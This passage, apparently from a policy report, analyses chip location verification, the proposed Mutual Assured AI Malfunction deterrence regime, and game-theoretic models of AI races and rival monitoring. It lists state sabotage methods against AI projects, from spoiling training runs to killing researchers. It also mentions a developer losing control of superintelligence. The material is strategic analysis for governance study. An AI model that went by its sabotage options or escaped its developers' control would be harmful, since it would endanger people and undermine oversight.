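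Nvidia replied in English and Chinese, insisting in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". It was also urging lawmakers in Washington to drop the idea of building such controls into hardware. CPO Magazine notes that Nvidia brought up the Clipper chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s that gave the government a way to listen in. The government abandoned the chip after a researcher found a flaw.

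Nvidia's denial could not settle the matter, because a company that had built a back door would have denied it too. In August, according to press reports, Chinese officials discouraged domestic companies from using the H20, especially for government work. In September they reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market.

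By December 2025 Nvidia had built software that could indicate which country a chip was in, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025). Customers could choose whether to install it. Nvidia now offers a tool called Fleet Intelligence, which estimates where chips are from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The tool is free and open source, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026).

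On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require non-American "neoclouds", companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, to verify the identity and location of their chips with the Fleet Intelligence tool. The data would be used in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls. The tool already covered more than 100,000 chips, a tiny part of the world's stock. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia gave no start date and did not explain what would happen to operators that refused, or whether BIS would receive data outside audits.

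None of this contradicts Nvidia's denial, since software that reports a location is not a kill switch. The location software was optional in December 2025, but a year later it was about to become compulsory for some customers. A Chinese official who predicted in 2025 that tracking would become compulsory would have been right about that, but would still have had no evidence of a back door.

### Fear, industrial policy or bargaining

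China had some reason to fear surveillance. One chip's location reveals little, but the locations of all Nvidia chips in China would show where much of its AI industry is. IAPS itself suggests that regulators could use such data to find large clusters and roughly estimate the size of the models being trained. Even if a location were off by up to 20 miles, satellites could find the site by searching only about 3,300 of China's 9.6 million square kilometres. A hidden shut-off would be worse still, because Washington could disable thousands of chips at once in a crisis.

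But China's treatment of a better Nvidia chip does not fit this explanation well. In January 2026 Beijing allowed three of China's largest technology companies to buy the H200, according to a Reuters report that the Washington Examiner cites. Nobody had shown in the meantime that Nvidia's chips were safe, and the company had just built location software. If Beijing had mainly feared back doors, it should have worried more about the H200, which would do more important work.

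Support for domestic chipmakers explains this difference better. By the conversion rates used earlier, Huawei's Ascend 910C has about five times the peak speed of an H20, so the H20 competed directly with a chip China could make. The H200 was faster than either. A government that wanted to help Huawei without holding back its AI companies would discourage the H20 and ration the H200.

It is also plausible that Beijing refused the H20 as a bargaining tactic, as McGuire believes. China complained about the chip in July, Washington offered the H200 in December, and Beijing approved purchases in January. But no H200s had arrived by April, and Faisal reports that Nvidia has since stopped selling those it had licences for. Beijing therefore seems more likely to have been protecting Huawei, unless it was holding out for Blackwells.

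Industrial policy probably best explains the overall pattern, while security fears explain why officials were stricter about government work. The two motives reinforce each other, because a government that thinks Washington might disable the chips it imports has good reason to want its own. Even if the accusation was largely tactical, the American bill made it easier to believe.

The dispute may also make it harder for the United States to monitor AI chips in China. If Chinese companies replace Nvidia's chips with Huawei's, American location checks will not cover the new chips.

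### The American case

Supporters of the Act regard it as ordinary law enforcement, because the check shows whether a buyer has kept its promise not to send its chips to China. The CAIS Action Fund argues that without location verification BIS must either restrict exports broadly, which helps Chinese competitors, or approve more exports and accept more smuggling. IAPS adds that such checks would not allow "invasive, unilateral monitoring", because chip owners would use them to support their own claims.

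The argument for location checks is good for chips sold to Malaysia, where an honest owner gives up almost nothing. It is weaker for chips sold legally to China, because confirming that an H20 was in China would do little to enforce export controls. A check accurate to 20 miles could not show whether the buyer had passed the chip to a military laboratory in the same city.

The defence bill contains two other chip measures besides the Act. One would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the other would restrict the equipment for making advanced chips. Beijing denounced the plan, as Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. The location check would help to enforce measures meant to keep China behind, though Americans may see it as a neutral tool.

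### Hardware that both sides could inspect

American companies design the location checks now on offer and American officials audit the results, so the checks allow monitoring in only one direction. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes an alternative for rivals who do not trust each other. Each AI chip would carry a separate "guarantee processor" inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor could confirm facts the parties had agreed to share, such as whether a training run had stayed within a limit, without revealing the model or the data.

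| | Location checks under American law | Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | Mostly Nvidia | Both sides, together or separately |
| Chips covered | American-designed chips sold abroad | Powerful AI chips in all member countries |
| Information reported | Identity and approximate location | Whatever the parties agree on |
| Power to stop a chip | Not required | Possible, if the parties agree |
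| Available now | Yes | No |

The hard part is trusting the processor. Aarne and Petrie warn that rivals examining an existing open-source design could miss a subtle flaw, and they mention suspicions that the NSA deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. A joint design would make such a flaw harder to hide, because each side would have to justify every choice to the other.

If the two sides could not work together, each could build its own guarantee processor, and every device could contain both. The device would accept an answer only if the two processors agreed, so neither side could falsify a report alone. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the device might lock if the processors disagreed. That would stop some cheating, but it would also create a kill switch, because either side could disable the other's chips by making its own processor give wrong answers. A device that only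 reported the disagreement would be safer for both sides.

Inspectors from each side would also watch the factories and test a random sample of devices. If they tested one in every 1,000, they would have a 63% chance of picking at least one of 1,000 compromised devices. With 100 compromised devices the chance would be about 10%, and with only one it would be 0.1%. Sampling would therefore work well against a large secret cluster but hardly at all against a spy who needed only one altered device to steal a model.

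Some of these ideas could also make ordinary location checks more acceptable. The chip could confirm only that it was outside a forbidden country, without giving its position. The owner could see each report before sending it, much as host countries received copies of every photograph under the Treaty on Open Skies. The part that handled the check could be made physically unable to disable the chip, and changes to its firmware could require approval from both the buyer and an outside body. Fleet Intelligence's open code is a modest start, but a buyer who can read it still has to trust the chip it runs on. Applying the same checks to American data centres would do more than any technical change to answer the charge of spying, but Congress has shown no interest in this.

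Hardware that both governments trusted would still need an international body to run it and access to factories that both guard closely. It would also take years to spread, and until the chips now in use wore out, an agreement would have to account for them another way.

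## Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project

Until rivals have monitoring hardware that both trust, each must judge the other's AI by its own means. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed that states back those judgments with threats. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, a state that tried to dominate the others through AI would expect them to sabotage its project before it succeeded.

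### The proposal

The argument is about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A country that had it alone might invent weapons that overcame its rivals' nuclear deterrents. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia, for example. The developer might also lose control of the system, which would endanger its allies as well as its rivals. Other states would therefore want to stop the project, and Hendrycks and Khoja think those states could. The data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground, most laboratories have poor security, and only a few suppliers can make the best chips.

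A state sabotaging a rival's AI project would start by spying, then covertly spoil a training run, and in the extreme case destroy data centres or their power supply. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review published by the think tank IAPS, Delaney adds hiring criminals to cut cables, killing leading researchers and setting off nuclear weapons high above the United States to burn out electronics. Delaney thinks the more extreme attacks are much less likely.

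The attacker needs to know more at each step of escalation. To begin spying, it only needs to know which companies matter. To spoil a training run, it must know which run is dangerous and get into the system. Afterwards it must find out whether the attack worked, or it may escalate for no reason. Before bombing a data centre, it would want to be sure the building holds the dangerous project rather than a bank's records.

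The victim also has to recognize the sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM works even if nobody can tell who carried out an attack, since the project is disrupted either way. But they also want early attacks to serve as warnings that a rival has crossed a line, and a company that blames a ruined training run on faulty software will not know it has been warned.

The measures meant to keep MAIM stable include building data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and discussing in advance which activities would provoke which response. States would also avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals saw it as an attempt to break away. Above all, they would help each other to tell dangerous projects from data centres that "merely run consumer-facing AI services", at first mostly through spying and later through agreed verification.

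### Whether states would strike, and whether they should prepare to

Delaney separates two claims that readers of the proposal often confuse: a prediction that sabotage, or the fear of it, will stop any country from building superintelligence alone, and a recommendation that governments encourage this outcome and make it more stable. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an opinion article on the proposal, makes both claims, predicting that MAIM will become the default and adding that "we need to prepare now". The prediction has also become milder. *On the rationality of deterring ASI*, an online summary of the proposal, says that states "may preventively sabotage" competing projects, while the paper's April 2025 version says that they may threaten to do so.

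Delaney takes the case of a leading United States and a worried China, and breaks the prediction into three premises.

| Premise | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence | about 70% |
| If so, China's sabotage delays American AI by at least six months | about 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | about 60% |

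Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25% chance of success. Delaney does not calculate it, but the same numbers also imply a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China carries out serious sabotage and the United States does not back down. That would not always mean war, since the Americans might simply move their work to better-protected sites, but it is a large risk compared with the chance of success.

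The first premise depends as much on how a country interprets its intelligence as on the intelligence itself. Delaney expects China to follow American work closely, but notes that influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans that today's kind of AI can lead to superintelligence. They might see an American breakthrough and not believe in its consequences. The lead might also be too small to matter. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, written with Delaney, Wildeford doubts that one country could gain a decisive advantage when the two are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a lead of a few months could become enormous once AI systems do the research themselves.

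Whether China would act on its fear is even harder to judge. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either power going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. They think an attack would be much more likely if the rival's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats mutual threats of sabotage as one of several possible futures. It suggests that this future may be the default, but expresses considerable uncertainty about how likely or stable it would be.

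Even if the prediction is right, the recommendation does not follow from it. A government that expects China to attack an American project could instead prepare to live with the threat or try to reassure China. Delaney points out that people who want MAIM to work should oppose the strongest computer security at AI laboratories, because it would stop the other side from monitoring them, while people who want the United States to race ahead should favour it. Preparing sabotage may also make an attack more likely. If Chinese engineers found American malware in their data centres, they could hardly tell whether it was meant to deter them or to be used in an imminent attack.

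### Four ways observation could fail

The fullest criticism of MAIM's reliance on observation is Jason Ross Arnold's commentary in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits. *Superintelligence Strategy* emphasises watching compute, chips and data centres, though it also mentions the professional activities of AI scientists. Arnold's first objection is that a rival watching these could miss a better algorithm. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, which is hard to hide. Their argument is weaker now, because a fairly modest cluster could have trained some of the leading Claude models of 2026, so a rival that watched only the largest data centres could miss the training of a leading model.

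Progress may also come too fast for spies to report and governments to respond. Arnold cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenario of a "fast takeoff" lasting minutes, hours or days. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, another critic, worries about one lasting days to weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months to years. Delaney agrees that this is likely and adds that a very slow takeoff might give nobody a decisive lead, leaving no reason to attack. Even a year might be too short. American intelligence took about four years to correct its missile gap estimates, and it was looking for missiles, which satellites could photograph. Arnold also fears that each government, knowing the other might strike at the first sign of a breakthrough, would try to strike first.

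The number of places to watch also makes monitoring difficult. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on the most advanced models, many with several sites, and more in allied countries, such as Mistral in France. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that AI-assisted verification could help once development needs less hardware and spreads out, but places this in the far future. Arnold objects that the tools may arrive only after they are needed.

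Spying could also provoke a crisis, because the victim cannot easily tell it from theft. The superpowers tolerated some of each other's spying during the Cold War, but Arnold doubts that they would do so if they thought the winner would rule the loser. Hacking adds to the risk, because a hacker with enough access to monitor a training run may also be able to sabotage it. A company that discovers an intruder therefore cannot be sure whether it has caught a spy or a saboteur.

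These difficulties do not affect both countries equally. Arnold thinks American laboratories are much easier to penetrate than Chinese ones. China's open models only partly make up for this, because they don't show what a company is still working on.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but say this applies to any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They are right that a frightened government with poor intelligence would be dangerous even without MAIM. But a government that had taken their advice would already have the weapons and plans for sabotage, so it could act sooner on a mistaken belief about its rival. The parts of their proposal that improve visibility would be worth having even without the threat of sabotage.

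### Choosing warning signs

The most visible signs of AI progress are common even when there is no threat, as were the parked cars and blood drives that the KGB monitored for signs of war.

| Possible warning sign | Innocent explanation | Visible from outside? |
|---|---|---|
| Very large chip purchases | A new cloud service | Mostly |
| A data centre with its own power station | More customers | Yes |
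| Leading scientists stop publishing | Commercial secrecy | Yes |
| Leading scientists move to one site | A merger or a new office | Partly |
| A company takes chips away from customers for research | Work on its next product | Hardly |
| AI systems carry out AI research without people | Few | Hardly |

Hendrycks and Khoja choose the last of these as their main red line. They call it an "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research and development that is fully autonomous, not just assisted by AI. It is a good red line in one respect, because it is closely connected to the danger they fear and has few innocent explanations. But an intelligence recursion happens in software, on chips a company may already own, so an outsider would probably need a source inside the laboratory to detect it.

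Recursion also has no clear starting point. Rendall and colleagues think its early stages may already be visible in the work that coding agents do at AI companies. If a spy reported that AI was doing 80% of a laboratory's research, up from 70% in the spring, the government would learn something important but have no obvious moment to act. Delaney worries that a country could exploit this by advancing in steps too small to provoke a response.

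Hendrycks and Khoja do not think a red line has to be precise. American generals have hinted that they might answer a devastating cyberattack on essential infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and nobody has tested exactly how devastating it would have to be. But the comparison leaves out that everyone would notice if the American power grid went down, whereas a rival might cross a vague line in AI without anyone outside the company knowing.

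### One chip purchase, seen by two rivals

Arnold gives the example of a large Chinese purchase of chips for a national cloud service. In an illustration with invented figures, Washington initially sees a 5% chance that China has a secret crash programme. China would make a purchase this large 90% of the time if it had such a programme and 30% of the time if it did not. The purchase alone would raise Washington's estimate to about 14%.

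A poorly informed government would have to decide on that basis, but a well-informed one could find out whether ordinary businesses were renting the chips. It could also find out whether the chips were spread over many cities or packed into one site, where they could more easily train a model together. Suppose a real cloud service has visible customers 90% of the time and scattered sites 80% of the time, while a crash programme, which might use a small cloud service as cover, has them 30% and 20% of the time. If the two signs are independent, the government's suspicion changes as follows.

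| What Washington knows | Probability of a crash programme |
|---|---|
| Only that China bought the chips | 14% |
| Customers and scattered sites | 1.3% |
| Customers, but one site | 17% |
| Scattered sites, but no customers | 22% |
| One site and no customers | 82% |

If Washington thinks missing a crash programme would be ten times as harmful as attacking a harmless project, it should attack when it puts the chance of a crash programme above about 9%. With poor information, it would sabotage the project behind every such purchase. With good information, it would spare 72% of the genuine cloud services and still attack 94% of the crash programmes. It would attack the other 28% of cloud services because some have only one site or are slow to find customers, and this mixed evidence would leave Washington more suspicious than the purchase alone would.

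If missing a programme would be only four times as harmful, the threshold is 20%. The poorly informed government would then never attack, so China could run a crash programme without risking an attack from it. The well-informed government would still attack 70% of crash programmes and 10% of real cloud services.

In both cases the poorly informed government treats the two kinds of buyer alike. Deterrence then fails, because it works only if a state is safer when it holds back. China could help by disclosing its customers and sites, but this would also show a rival where to strike.

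The well-informed government could lose its advantage if it were in a hurry. Customers may arrive months after the chips, and a government that expected a breakthrough within weeks might not wait for them. A mistaken attack could also do more damage than its planners intended. Hospitals, banks and perhaps the armed forces would use a national cloud service, and Delaney warns that because AI infrastructure is so closely tied to economic and military power, the victim may see sabotage of it as a much larger attack.

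### What unequal sight does to the threat

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary from the research organisation RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that even with perfect intelligence, the threat would give a rival little reason to stop. A country that gives up its AI programme under threat loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. If sabotage succeeded 80% of the time, a country that pressed on would still have a 20% chance of getting superintelligence, while one that stopped would have none. They also call the threat "unilateral and coercive" and warn of attacks based on poor intelligence.

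Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage is self-defence. On incentives, they argue that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend heavily on protection, and might choose a safer method of research if others threatened only the most dangerous ones. The second point is their best answer, because a country that gave up only autonomous AI research could keep the rest of its AI industry. But it makes observation even more important, since the attacker must be able to tell whether work inside a rival's laboratory has become autonomous AI research.

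They are less convincing when they treat heavy protection as evidence of hostility. They write that if a rival strengthens its defences and rejects demands for transparency, other states will have ample confirmation of its belligerent intentions. Yet American companies have been tightening security partly to prevent theft of their models, and a company would take many of the same steps to guard against sabotage.

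A state that cannot monitor its rival well makes a sabotage threat that is either less credible or more dangerous, depending on how frightened it is. If it is fairly calm, it will wait for evidence it is unlikely to get, so its rival can expect to hide a programme from it. If it is very frightened, it will act on ambiguous evidence, so its rival gains little by holding back. A state that can monitor its rival well can make a more credible threat and will attack fewer harmless projects. The danger then is a deliberate attack on a project that is a real threat, since clear evidence of a coming breakthrough might persuade a government to risk war with a nuclear power.

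The effect of a monitoring gap also depends on which country is worse at monitoring the other. In 2025 the gap may have favoured stability, because China, which was behind in AI and so had more to fear, could monitor its rival more easily, as American laboratories were easier to penetrate than Chinese ones. That may be changing as American companies tighten their security and keep their strongest models for internal use. Better security would make it harder for China to monitor American projects and to damage them quietly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that if AI projects can resist cyberattacks, deterrence would have to rely on threats of missile strikes, which would be unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves expect that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals'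 work.

Poor security is still undesirable in itself, because it also lets criminals and hostile governments steal dangerous models. But securing laboratories without alarming rivals will require giving those rivals another way to see what the laboratories are doing.

### Later alternatives

Two of MAIM's critics at RAND have since worked on plans that rely less on threats. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to make AI industries more resilient, so that an attack would achieve less. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and reassurance. These plans do nearly the opposite of MAIM, which needs AI projects to remain vulnerable. A resilient industry gives a frightened rival less reason to attack on weak evidence, but the rival might still wonder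 whether the new defences protected a bid for dominance.

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts developments in AI, published a different plan, *AI 2040*, which it explicitly presents as a recommendation and not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group wants the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown" that would delay superintelligence until 2040. The plan keeps a form of mutual threat, but as the penalty for abandoning the agreement.

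*A short summary of AI 2040* explains that under this "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction", each country would build its new data centres where its rival could easily seize them, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the agreement collapsed, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese data centres, and China would destroy its own chips to keep them out of American hands. In Mongolia, the roles would be reversed. Neither government would have to find the other's computing power in a hurry or guess what it was being used for.

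The scheme still depends on finding nearly all the other chips beforehand. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten blog post by Scott Alexander, who helped write the plan, says the group thinks inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing chips from sales records and by looking for large data centres. The group calculates that a secret project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than ten years to reach a decisive advantage. If China has about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, 1.5% would be 42,000. Public estimates of China's total differ by 3 million, so the inspectors would need far better records than outside analysts have.

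Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, accepts that building so many data centres is wise only if both verification and destruction are reliable. The destruction may be harder to test in advance. A government might hesitate to destroy billions of dollars' worth of its own chips, especially if it hoped to negotiate their return. It might also destroy them too soon, after a false report that the other side had broken the agreement.

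## What models of technology races say about observing a rival

Plans to deter or restrain AI projects usually assume that rivals would be safer if they could see each other better. Game theorists can test this assumption by changing what the rivals in a model know and leaving everything else the same. In most of the models below, the danger is an accident that harms everyone, caused by rivals cutting corners on safety, rather than a deliberate attack. In most of them, the rivals can also see each other equally well, so applying the results to a monitoring gap requires some inference.

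### Knowing how close the rival is

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to every team. If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 minus its "enmity", so at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

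The table gives the risk of disaster for two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Enmity | μ | Teams know nothing | Each knows only its own capability | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

Complete ignorance is the safest condition because a team that does not know whether it is strong or weak cannot tell whether cutting corners would win it the race. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this condition. Companies now test their models constantly, so the condition describes them poorly and the last two columns matter more.

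If teams know only their own capability, weak teams take risks, and the winner has taken risks only if both teams are weak. If they also know each other's capability, a strong leader takes risks too whenever its rival is close behind. Two teams are close more often than both are weak, especially when capabilities vary widely. At high enmity, the extra knowledge therefore usually makes the race more dangerous. The exception is a race with low enmity in which capability matters little compared with risk-taking, as in the fourth row.

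The leader's safety in the last column equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.9, the leader's safety is only 0.11. The weaker team would then have to cut its own safety to about 0.01 to win, and it would gain no more than by letting the leader win. If the leader were any more careful, the weaker team would try to overtake it.

### When small leads decide the race

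The highest score always wins in that model, which leaves no room for luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep the capability, safety and enmity of the earlier model but make winning a matter of chance. If *k*₁ and *k*₂ are two states' scores, the first state wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp[−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂)])

*m* is the decisiveness of the race. At *m* = 0 each side has an even chance of winning whatever it does, and at very high values even a tiny lead settles the outcome. Each state weighs its chance of winning against the chance that the winner's technology fails. If two states know they are equally capable, each does best by choosing a safety level of 2/(*m* × enmity), again up to a maximum of 1. The table uses an enmity of 0.9.

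| Decisiveness (*m*) | Chance of winning with a score 0.1 higher | Risk of disaster between known equals |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 0% |
| 6 | 65% | 63% |
| 20 | 88% | 89% |

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when capabilities are public, rivals who learn they are far apart compete less, but those who learn they are close sacrifice safety to win. Sacrificing safety does little to help a rival win a less decisive race, so openness is safer than secrecy in such races. In their main example, openness becomes more dangerous than secrecy once *m*, the decisiveness of the race, passes about 6.

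That threshold is uncertain because two of the paper's formulas disagree where they should match. If every state has the same capability, a state gains no useful information by learning its own, so it should be equally careful whether or not it knows it. But at an enmity of 1, the formula for states that know nothing gives a safety of 2/*m* in this case, while the formula for states that know only their own capability gives about 1.4/*m*. The second formula therefore seems to exaggerate the danger of secrecy in less decisive races, where the paper finds openness safer.

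A smaller version of the game, solved directly from the same payoffs, supports the same conclusion. Suppose each state is equally likely to be strong or weak, with a gap of 0.6 between the two levels, an enmity of 0.9 and *m* = 4. The average risk is about 32% if each state knows only its own level and 36% if both states know both levels. When both levels are known, the risk is still lower for unequal rivals (28%) than for equal ones (44%). But it is doubtful that openness is safer on average whenever a race is uncertain.

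The paper's historical cases illustrate the two effects but don't test them very well. The paper presents the space race as a close contest that became riskier once Sputnik made Soviet progress public, and South Africa's nuclear programme as avoiding a race by staying secret. It uses the missile gap to illustrate a state taking risks because it privately believed it was far behind. But the Americans were acting on a false estimate, and building more missiles is different from building unsafe ones.

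The history of the atomic bomb is more useful for judging how decisive a race is. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments could forecast the remaining work much better, and spending and secrecy increased. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that a race may become more decisive, and so more dangerous, as it nears its end. If so, disclosing capabilities might be safer early in a race than late.

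In another version of the model, the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, so each state benefits less from its own caution. If winner and loser contribute equally to the risk and enmity is 0.9, states that know nothing about capabilities choose 45% less safety than when only the winner's tests are dangerous. The drop is smaller, or absent, if their incentive for safety was well above what full safety required.

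*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about close rivals, using a model in which states face a simpler choice. Two states that know the gap between them either pause or race to superintelligence, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. They are most tempted to race when they are nearly level. Uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes a pause easier to justify, but a better view of the rival might do little to reduce that uncertainty because it concerns the technology.

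### If only one side can see

None of these models covers a race in which one rival sees the other's capability and the other sees only its own. A rough extension of the fully decisive race, in which the highest score always wins, has the state that sees only its own capability act as it would if neither state could see the other's. The better-informed state knows this and picks the highest level of safety that still wins, if winning is worth the risk. With an enmity of 0.9, the risks of disaster are as follows.

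| Capabilities | Neither sees | Both see | Only the stronger sees | Only the weaker sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 0.9 | 47% | 89% | 43% | 57% |
| 1.0 and 0.5 | 47% | 44% | 24% | 47% |
| 1.0 and 0.2 | 47% | 11% | 9% | 47% |

In these models, a stronger state that can see its rival's progress learns how careful it can be without losing its lead. A weaker state that can see its rival's progress cuts corners on safety if it is close enough to overtake, and otherwise has no reason to change. This suggests that a monitoring gap is fairly safe when it favours the leader, but worse than mutual ignorance when it favours a close follower. China was behind in AI in 2025 and could probably see more of its rival's work than its rival could see of China's. That suits the plan to deter by sabotage, but by this reasoning it is the less safe arrangement.

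The result assumes that the state with the poor view of its rival does not adjust. If it knew its rival was watching, it would expect the rival to outbid it narrowly, and it might cut its own safety or choose less predictably. The last two columns therefore probably describe a secret intelligence advantage better than one both governments know about.

### An experiment on falling behind

People may not cut corners in the way these models assume. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them. Players competed in pairs as companies developing a technology. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The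 game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 points, but a winner who had played unsafely might lose everything. The chance of this loss was the winner's share of unsafe moves multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had played unsafely in six of nine rounds faced a 40% risk.

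The experimenters had predicted that players would choose more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that a player's general taste for risk would matter. They found neither effect, and the difference between the two risk groups was close to zero (Cohen's *d* of −0.03). When they looked for other patterns, the clearest was that players responded to their opponents. An opponent's unsafe move in the previous round raised the odds of an unsafe choice by a factor of 1.8 to 2.4, depending on the regression.

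The evidence about falling behind is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step of lead was associated with about 26% lower odds of an unsafe choice. This result was barely significant (*p* = 0.048) and lost significance without a control for the player's first move. After a round in which both had been unsafe, the same regression implies about 23% higher odds for each step of lead. According to the paper, none of these associations establishes cause.

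Both players saw each other's true progress, earnings, accumulated risk and last move throughout the game, so the experiment doesn't directly show how a player behaves when he wrongly believes he is behind. Its strongest result suggests that a state might cut corners if it believed, even wrongly, that its rival had done so, but testing this would require giving some players false information or withholding information from them. Each player's risk also threatened only that player, whereas an AI disaster could harm both sides.

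### Seeing a rival stop

Each rival may also watch for a sign that the other has given up the race. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance a dangerous technology until each stops for good. It suggests that the players could also be the United States and China. The risk of disaster depends on how far the more advanced firm has got, and disappears once both have stopped. A firm that stops keeps earning from what it has built, but its rival's further progress reduces those earnings. Once the risk is high enough, each firm wants both to stop but does not want to stop first.

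If each firm sees the other's decision at once, the race always ends before the technology passes a definite limit, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too. If firms learn of each other's decisions slowly, the first to stop may fall behind for a long time while the danger continues. Each firm may then keep racing forever because the other does, which makes disaster certain, although the firms could also settle on an outcome in which both stop. Under fairly general conditions, fast enough detection rules out endless racing, and the race then passes the limit by an amount roughly proportional to the average delay.

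If the rates in the model's main example are read as annual, a firm's profits grow by 50% a year with its own progress and shrink by 25% a year with its rival's. The discount rate is 10%, and racing carries a 63% chance of disaster within a year. Endless racing can sustain itself only if a firm takes more than 15 years on average to notice that its rival has stopped. The threshold is this high because the firms have so much to gain from stopping.

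Faster detection has a different effect when each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that will never stop. Suppose, in the same example, that each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop.

| Average delay before a firm notices a stop | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|
| More than about 2.3 years | Willing firms stop together, or both race forever |
| About 7 months to 2.3 years | Both always race forever |
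| Less than about 7 months | A willing firm can gain by stopping first |

When firms can see each other's actions only after a long delay, a firm that has agreed to stop on a certain day gains little by continuing until it can confirm that its rival has stopped, because it would risk disaster for years in the meantime. A shorter delay reduces that risk, so each firm prefers to wait for confirmation, and neither stops. If the delay is shorter still, a firm can stop first and expect a willing rival to follow soon.

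In the example, this setback occurs only if each firm puts the chance that its rival is willing to stop between about 7% and 12%. Above that range, faster detection moves the firms directly from the first row to the third. Two governments that deeply distrust each other could fall within the range, but the model is a poor reason to reject better monitoring in general.

Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms detect a stop equally fast. If detection speeds differed, a firm's incentive to stop first would depend on how quickly its rival notices the stop, and its temptation to wait would depend on how quickly it notices its rival stopping. One can infer from their equations that the country that is easier to observe is better placed to stop first. One good observer could be enough to end the race, provided the country that stops first trusts its better-informed rival to follow. This works only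 because stopping is permanent in the model, so the rival cannot stop and then secretly start again.

### Seeing a rival speed up

A slowdown that either side can reverse is harder to maintain. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a second paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models two firms that can change their speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady pace. Disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. Both firms can avoid it by "pacing", or advancing only as fast as safety research does, and each can threaten to race if the other speeds up.

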